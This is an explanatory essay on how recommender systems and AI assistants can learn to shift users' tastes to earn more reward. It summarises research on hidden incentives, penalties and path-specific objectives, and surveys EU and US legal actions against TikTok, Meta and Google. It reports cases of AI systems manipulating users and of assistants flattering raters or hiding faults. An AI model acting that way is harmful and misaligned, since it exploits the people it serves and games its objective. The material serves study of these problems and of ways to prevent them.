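*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Training can raise the score by improving the predictions or by making the audience easier to predict, either by driving away users whose clicks are hard to guess or by changing the interests of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the audience as a form of cheating, but it raises the score just as better predictions do.

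Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar argument in his book *Human Compatible*. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites his claim that the user's mind is the environment a recommender acts on, and that the recommender learns to change it in ways that earn more reward.

Suppose a feed shows someone two political videos in a row, and each can be mild or extreme. A mild video earns 0.5 points of engagement each time. An extreme video earns 0.4 at first because the user finds it slightly off-putting, but it shifts their taste, so a second extreme video earns 0.9.

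| Plan | First video | Second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that counts only the reward from the next video picks the mild one, but a system that adds up both rewards picks the extreme one, even if it gives the second reward much less weight. If it multiplies the second reward by some fraction d, the extreme plan has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.9d is more than 0.5 + 0.5d, which is true for any d above 0.25.

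The extreme plan wins only because the user's preferences shift. If they had stayed the same, the second extreme video would have earned 0.4, like the first, and the plan would have lost with a total of 0.8.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) finds such incentives by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from the system's choice of video to the user's taste, and another from taste to engagement. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a test from this line of research, under which a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The user's taste lies on such a path.

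An incentive in this sense means only that a certain behaviour would raise the score, not that the system wants to do it or that training will discover it. As Ashton and Franklin point out, when engagement rises, the system may have become good at its job, or it may have altered its users until the job became easy. The company may not know which has happened.

### Why short-sighted training is not enough

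In the example, a company could avoid the problem by training the system to maximise only the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether such a system would stay short-sighted.

One test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore does better over time, but one that considers only the current round should always defect. Defecting is the right answer in this test, because a learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, as a video feed does when it picks an extreme video.

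Ordinary short-sighted learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Many learners now failed the test by cooperating. Each still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher when the outer procedure compared them, so it copied them. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

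The failure can also occur without an outer procedure. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs without one, even when it ignored future rewards. When a learner usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −0.5, so cooperating can look like the better move in the current round.

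The same thing could plausibly happen in a company. Engineers might train a feed to maximise the next click, then compare several versions in A/B tests and keep the one with the best figures after a month. If one version has shifted its users' tastes in a profitable direction, it will have an advantage in the test, even though its training rewarded only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This "context swapping" brought failures in the simple tests close to their original level, though with small populations and frequent comparisons learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate recommendations but also larger changes in users' interests. The extra change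 appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that the problem could grow as systems improve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows another way a system can look short-sighted when it isn't. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, by predicting how long the user would watch over the whole session. If a company does this and repeatedly retrains the predictor on the results, and the predictions are good enough, the process is equivalent to a standard method for finding the best long-term strategy. In the two-video example, the predictor would learn that sessions with an extreme opening earn 1.3 in total, and the next version would open with the extreme video. The paper notes that real predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder recommendations,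 so nobody knows how closely a real feed approaches this result.

No length of planning is safe in general, because short-sighted systems cause problems too. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system trained only to get today's click will choose that headline, while one trained on longer-term results may not. YouTube explored longer-term training for several reasons, one of which was to avoid clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a shift in taste is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the shift if the new taste yields more reward on average than the old one.

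### Penalising changes in taste

A company could instead predict how a new recommender would change people and train it to avoid those changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-step method for this.

First, they train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's current tastes from their history, and it learns by checking whether those tastes would explain the person's next choice. Next, they use the model to simulate how people would react to an unreleased recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history, updates the estimated tastes and repeats the process. Finally, they compare the resulting tastes with "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust. As crude stand-ins for these, they use the tastes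 people started with and the tastes people would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

The new training objective adds together three scores for each recommendation:

Score = engagement under current tastes + engagement under starting tastes + engagement under "natural" tastes

If the user's taste in the two-video example would have stayed the same under random recommendations, the mild plan scores 1.0 three times, or 3.0, and the extreme plan scores 1.3 + 0.8 + 0.8, or 2.9. But if the second extreme video earned 1.1 instead of 0.9, the extreme plan would win by 3.1 to 3.0. The penalty lowers the score for changing people, but a plan that changes them can still win.

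Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes they could observe directly. The recommenders in this table trained on those users. Higher numbers are better.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

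Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender pleased its users most at the time, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' starting tastes. The penalty largely fixed this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, to a level only about 8% below that of the short-sighted recommender. The paper describes the 30% loss as slight. A company might disagree, since Meta reported a far smaller gain in Instagram use to its investors.

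In practice, a company would have to rely on the model's estimates of people's tastes. These ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's score by users' starting tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An engineer using the estimates would have chosen correctly between two recommenders, but could have been misled about whether a single recommender was safe.

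### Ignoring the gains from changing people

Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the incentive than penalise its results. They first identify the *delicate* parts of the world, where designers can't easily say what things should be like and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs the system should encourage, but they can still train it without giving it an incentive to change them.

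Their example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward for every action as if the person were still standing there. The short path is then worth nothing even after a push, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path, but it gains nothing by pushing them.

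They call this a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the effects that reach the reward by permitted paths:

Value of an action = the reward it would bring if the delicate things developed as they would have under a default action

In the two-video example, with the mild video as the default, the calculation leaves the user's taste unchanged. The second extreme video therefore counts for 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the mild plan scores 1.0 and the extreme plan 0.8. The company can estimate how tastes would develop by default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how tastes normally drift, or freezing them at their present state.

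Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on a version of Krueger's news simulation. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Drift continued because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topic and strengthens their interest in it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

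The method's most serious limit is that it protects people only if their tastes are *stable*, which here means that a system with no incentive to change those tastes is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in content that is also radicalising. A system that serves this user's present interests will radicalise them, even if it has no incentive to.

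The method also requires someone to decide what is delicate. In the simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may build loyalty by serving people well. But by that measure, the teacher's late nights would also count as loyalty. Beliefs are also hard to observe, and experiments outside a simulation generally can't show how much of a long-term effect passed through a change in the user.

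### The trouble with simulated users

All of these experiments used simulated people, and the researchers who ran them have made much of the sharpest criticism. Krueger and colleagues stress that their recommender changes users' interests "by construction", because they programmed the simulated users to like what it shows them. In the penalty experiments, users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to push people towards those tastes. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that the system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have the same link between tastes and predictability.

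Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), describes a similar result by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They found that a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' political preferences in a simulation where seeing opposing views made people more polarised. Sparr trained recommenders to change opinions deliberately, but says the thesis isn't meant to prove that this is happening or is even possible with current methods.

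Simulation results are better evidence about training methods than about real feeds. When two recommenders are tested on the same simulated users and only one causes a large shift in their tastes, the difference must come from the recommenders. The results can't establish how often real feeds shift people's tastes, because the simulated frequency depends on the researchers' assumptions.

Carroll and colleagues hoped to rely less on assumptions by using records of behaviour to learn how tastes change, but they still had to assume how people's tastes affect their choices. Their estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a wrong assumption, though this test again used simulated users. With real users, a company can check whether the model predicts clicks but can't directly observe the tastes behind them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much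 unwanted or manipulative influence occurs in practice, which requires evidence from real users.

### Asking people which changes they want

Both repairs treat a change in someone's taste as suspect, but people often want their tastes to change. Someone may use a feed to get into jazz, or ask an assistant to help them enjoy exercise. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a system also has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

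A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. People can also wish they liked something more, such as mushrooms. Viewing records don't show these wishes. People also care about how they change. They may be glad when reading changes their minds but resent it if a company arranges the same change for its own purposes. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be hidden, so they could still object after the app had told the teacher everything.

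They suggest that a recommender could warn people how a recommendation might affect them, much as film ratings warn about violence. It could also tell someone that their viewing suggests they like 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. If the person says no, it could treat that viewing as an anomaly.

Asking people is more respectful than guessing, but a system can't warn someone about a change it can't predict, and prediction is also the hard part of the penalty method. People may not know what they will come to value. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences. In the two-video example, training might favour videos that make the user proud of liking extreme politics, and the user would then approve of everything that followed. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender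 could change them.

### Which version of the person counts?

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. A few weeks later, she tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that an assistant can't simply do what its user prefers, because her preferences have changed. The problem is worse if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat vegetables.

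Standard methods for training AI systems describe a situation by its possible states, the actions available, how actions lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that assigns a reward to each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. In their framework, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the person also has a "cognitive state" that includes anything affecting their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The teacher could be in one cognitive state at three in the afternoon and another at one in the morning.

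The main example is Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist. At first, he gives 10 points to a round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. After the first exposure, he believes the theories and gives 100 to each round that shows them. Over three rounds, leaving him alone earns 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores, each based on how he feels at the time, will therefore convert him.

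Neither the original Bob nor the converted Bob has an obvious right to decide whether the conversion should happen. One could object that the original Bob would have given it a lower score if he really minded. But if he may lower his score to −1,000 to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his to secure it. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both.

Carroll and colleagues give another case in which that assumption leads to an odd result. A person initially values the system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Once influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states the person would rather the system did nothing, yet the system gets the most reward by influencing them at every step except the last, because the person rates both options higher in the altered state. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement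 that the person makes in both states, though someone who cares only about how good people feel might accept the result.

They compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Favours turning people into whoever is easiest to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
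| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
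| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Someone has to know which version is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come closest to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training assistants on human ratings to the final objective or, on another reading, the myopic objective. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so they may rate it highly because it flatters them or because its faults are hidden. Williams and colleagues later tested this possibility on chatbots.

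The obvious remedy, relying on the person's initial judgement, works in the two-video example but can fail in other cases. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company recorded his preferences, the system would act to keep him one, pushing him back if he began to have doubts. The remedy can also fail someone who starts with an admirable goal. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet, though the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served his original ambition would persuade him to become one and keep him writing long after he had come to hate it.

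Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. It extends a condition proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that a nudge is acceptable if people judge it beneficial both before and after. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. But if even one possible version of the person prefers inaction to everything else, the assistant isn't allowed to act.

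That would rule out some help that people may later be grateful for. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she will feel energetic and want more nudges. Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana towards exercise but not Bob towards conspiracy theories, and no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires considering what the change is or how it comes about.

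Carroll and colleagues chose their tiny examples to expose weaknesses, so the examples show that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. The framework also assumes that designers know every version of the person and how each one arises. In practice, designers would have to estimate both, which makes the real problem harder.

### No neutral baseline

Most of these repairs compare a person with how they would have been otherwise. For a feed, it isn't clear what "otherwise" means. Researchers have used a chronological feed, a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all as the baseline. But Farquhar and colleagues found in their simulation that even random recommendations can shift tastes. Someone without the platform might read a novel or watch partisan television, and would change in either case.

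Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared their users with people who could see and take in everything available, without a recommender choosing for them. No such people exist, so the researchers used random recommendations as an approximation. Ashton and Franklin praise the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change but find this definition of it inadequate. The result can depend on which comparison is chosen. The app has taken an hour of sleep from the teacher if she would otherwise have been in bed, but it has taken nothing from her if she would otherwise have been on another app that was just as absorbing.

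Assistants raise a version of the same problem. Inaction would presumably mean not answering, but when someone has asked whether to leave their job, silence isn't neutral, and a deliberately bland answer could also affect the decision.

Even a perfect baseline would show only what the system had changed, not whether the change was bad. People's preferences can get worse without a system's influence, and a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to change its users. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They add that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would face this choice, and commercial pressure makes matters worse.

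They remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. But a company's misjudgement would affect far more people than a friend's.

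## The case for holding these systems to product safety rules

Regulators can require airbags without working out what each driver values, because they know that cars crash, that airbags reduce injuries, and that few buyers could test an airbag themselves. Some people want to treat feeds and assistants the same way. They ask what harm a company could have foreseen and whether it did enough to reduce it, rather than which version of a user should judge an influence.

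In *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC compares social media platforms to a charger that starts a fire and to airbags that fail in a crash. It argues that platforms are products too, and that companies should answer for the injuries their products cause.

People who hold this view think users can't be relied on to protect themselves. The harm may build up over hundreds of videos, none of them worrying on its own, so there is no obvious moment to stop. The teacher could set a screen-time limit, but she would have to obey it at one in the morning, when she is least able to. The company can see late-night use across millions of accounts and change the app for all of them at once.

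### Europe's duty to assess and reduce risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, imposes a duty of this kind on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains the duty's two main parts. Article 34 requires a company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and how the design of its recommender system affects those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. The duty is separate from the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems, and it applies even if nobody at the company meant any harm.

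A company can produce a risk assessment without learning much about the risk. In its 2025 report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme can harm people's wellbeing even when every video obeys its rules. It didn't rate this risk separately, but rated a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos. Yet Isola points out that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so those figures don't show whether it works.

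### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the European Commission issued three preliminary findings against the design of feeds. The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode", and TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls.

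On 10 July the Commission made much the same complaint about Facebook and Instagram, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) sets out. The third finding, on 6 November, was again about TikTok, but this time about its "For You" feed. The remedies show how the cases differ:

| Finding | Scrolling, autoplay and breaks | Recommender |
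|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective screen-time breaks, including at night | Adapt it |
| Facebook and Instagram, July | Turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default; add effective screen-time breaks | Make it less engagement-oriented |
| TikTok's "For You" feed, November | None listed | Rely more on stated preferences; stop using viewing time; make user controls easier to find and use; test the algorithm regularly |

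Infinite scroll and autoplay affect how easily the next video arrives, while the recommender determines which video it is. A chronological feed of friends' posts can scroll forever without learning from its users, and a recommender can learn that someone lingers over videos about weight loss even if they have to press a button before each one.

In its November finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the algorithm learns to recommend more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what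 I eat in a day". Officials said that such videos could look harmless on their own but do damage through repetition.

The finding also applies to a user who asks for fewer gambling videos and then lingers over the next one. The Commission says TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing "not interested" takes two points off a topic's score and watching a video to the end adds half a point. After the user finishes five more videos on the topic, it scores higher than before the complaint. That would fit the officials' account that the button stops working after a while.

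Martin also describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The case shows that TikTok had recognised the danger and built a possible safeguard, though not that the safeguard would have saved him. It is also awkward for regulators, because the DSA requires safeguards that work, and the most reliable way to test one is to compare users who have it with users who don't.

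Assistants that learn from approval could raise similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) links to a report that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the same risk duties. OpenAI might then have to assess whether training on thumbs-up ratings makes ChatGPT more likely to flatter someone in distress. It is less clear how far rules for search engines apply to private conversations, such as one about a user's marriage.

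### Findings that are not yet decisions

The three findings are provisional. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before it rules. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok called the Commission's statements in November "fundamentally inaccurate", and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission can test that last claim, and says it has found the controls inadequate.

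Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), written after the July finding, accepts that compulsive design is a serious harm but doubts that the Commission's approach is lawful. A public authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough to foresee. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, yet the Commission wants Meta to turn both off by default. It could have published guidelines first, as it did on the protection of minors. The article suggests that the Commission is using the findings mainly as negotiating leverage. The Commission fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings, so a decision on TikTok or Meta may not come until 2027 or later, followed by years of appeals.

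The usual argument for broad safety standards is that no legislator can list every dangerous feature a company might invent. The November finding is also closer to the text of the law than the other two, because Article 34 names recommender systems and TikTok's own report described the risk of repetition. But a company can know about a risk without knowing that the law requires it to stop using viewing time. Guidelines would make that requirement clear, and there is little reason not to write them.

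### Two American juries

In the United States, the product safety argument reached juries first. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total, or $4.2 million.

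The court asked the jurors whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created those problems. Her lawyers concentrated on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. They challenged infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. EPIC adds "harmful forms of algorithmic amplification" to the list. The verdict covered the design as a whole, so it doesn't establish that a feed that learns from behaviour would have harmed her without the other features.

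The New Mexico verdict, a day earlier, has even less to do with learning. In a case about Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, the jury found that the company had broken state consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The larger award was therefore for misleading customers and had almost nothing to do with recommendation algorithms or autoplay. In a second phase, due to begin in May, a judge was to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance.

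Meta and Google said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

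A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, ended without a verdict because both companies settled. Jury selection began on 28 October, with endless scrolling again among the features at issue, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Meta settled two days later. Snap settled on 2 November, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the company reached deals with both plaintiffs. The theory that persuaded the first jury has therefore been fully tried before a jury only once in a case brought by an individual, although about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending when that jury reached its verdict.

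### Is the evidence of harm good enough?

Meta and Google told the Los Angeles jury that science has not proved a causal link between social media and poor mental health. Their lawyers pointed to records of abuse in the plaintiff's home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. The jury could accept much of this and still find for the plaintiff, because a substantial factor in her harm need not be the only one. But the verdict concerned one person, so it can't be used to estimate how these apps affect teenagers in general.

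Safety regulators can reasonably act before they have that estimate. If TikTok stopped using viewing time and the rabbit holes turned out to be harmless, the downside would be a somewhat duller feed. The weak evidence is more of a problem when someone has to judge whether a safeguard has worked. The Commission's 20,000 videos can show what TikTok recommends, and a later sample could show whether it recommends less of the same material, but neither alone would show whether anyone's mental health had changed.

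### Rules that only large firms can afford

Meta can pay for lawyers, auditors and risk reports more easily than a company trying to compete with it, so safety rules may protect the firms they are aimed at. The DSA largely avoids this by reserving its systemic risk duties for very large services. American negligence suits have no such threshold, and a $6 million award that is trivial to Meta could close a start-up. Such awards would add up to a serious sum for Meta only if there were many of them. For example, 2,000 would total $12 billion.

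### Freedom of expression

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company, but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to understand what they are cheering for. One worry is that design and speech are hard to separate. People wouldn't scroll for hours if there were no posts to see, so a company that is liable for compulsive use may protect itself by showing fewer lawful posts on painful subjects. Someone who posts about recovering from an eating disorder could then lose the audience that most needs to hear from them.

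The companies have also invoked the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices such as what a newspaper puts on its front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated curating a feed by a platform's own content standards as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how users behave. Defenders of learning systems may therefore have to choose between arguing that a feed merely reflects what users want and arguing that it is the company's own speech, because the first argument weakens the second.

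European officials reply that the November case isn't about removing content. That is true, but some of their remedies affect speech more than others. Breaking up runs of videos about sadness requires someone to decide what counts as sad and how much of it is too much, whereas a company can stop using viewing time as a signal without judging any video. Rules about which behavioural signals a company may use are therefore easier to defend on free-speech grounds than rules about which subjects it may repeat.

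### Paternalism

Zuckerberg made a version of the paternalism objection to the Los Angeles jury when he asked why people who weren't having a good experience "would keep using the product". An adult may want to watch forty videos about dieting, and it isn't obvious that an EU regulator should prevent it.

The objection is weak when applied to children, since most people already accept that adults should make some choices for them. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

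Whether a safety rule overrides an adult's choice depends on the rule. A compulsory break at midnight does, but turning autoplay off by default doesn't, provided users can turn it back on. A rule that makes the "not interested" button work enforces a choice the user has already made, so even Sugden, who puts the opportunity to choose before welfare, could welcome it.

A complete ban on using viewing time is harder to defend this way. Many people never press a feedback button, and a feed that ignored how long they watched would have much less information about what they want. Regulators could let adults opt back in, but some of those who did would be the people the ban was meant to protect. Whether the ban would respect or override users' wishes depends on which is the better guide to what they want, the buttons they press or the time they spend watching.

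## Does what people click show what they value?

People often watch things they later say they didn't want. Defenders of learning from behaviour tend to think that what people watch shows what they value, while holders of the other three views suspect that people spend a lot of time on things they don't value. The evidence from feeds and assistants doesn't fully support either side.

### Chips and salad

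Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen and, if it likes the current item, moves on to the next before the reflective self has any say. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self loses interest.

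A visit therefore has two parts. At first the reflective self is getting something out of it. Each item is worth v on average, minus W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep going, with probability p each time, and every extra item costs W and brings nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average:

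Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and a company gradually makes its videos more moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (would be 19) | 0 (would be −4) |

Visits get longer while the benefit shrinks. In the last row, the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app, so the user stops opening it. The company sees use rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

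A visit of 14 items could also be good for the user. If the videos weren't moreish but held the reflective self's interest for 14 items instead of 10, the benefit would be 7. An A/B test that measured only visit length would give the same result in both cases.

The company in this model wants only to make users happy, so its mistake doesn't depend on greed. A charity whose browser plug-in re-ranked people's feeds by their past activity would make the same mistake. But the model doesn't imply that engagement is always bad. If videos that leave people wanting more are also more enjoyable, visits and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge, and a company that knows only how long people stay can't tell when that happens.

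The model shows that more use can mean less benefit, but not how often this happens. It may also understate the harm apps do, because it assumes that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them and will stay away if it isn't worth it. The teacher who is still scrolling at one in the morning may misjudge this every night. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is close to the assumption that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised in behavioural economics. Someone may feel that they ought to read long articles about trade policy but get more out of football clips, and it isn't obvious that their sense of duty should be treated as their real preference.

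### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users about the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including which emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

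Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from that of the person's choice of whom to follow. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological set. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
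| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked set were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. They left readers feeling worse about those opponents and slightly better about their own side. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after ranked tweets. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less of the other three, because they thought a company would want its users to come back in a good mood.

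Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, which slightly supports learning from behaviour. But they preferred the chronological set for political tweets, where the ranking increased anger most, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

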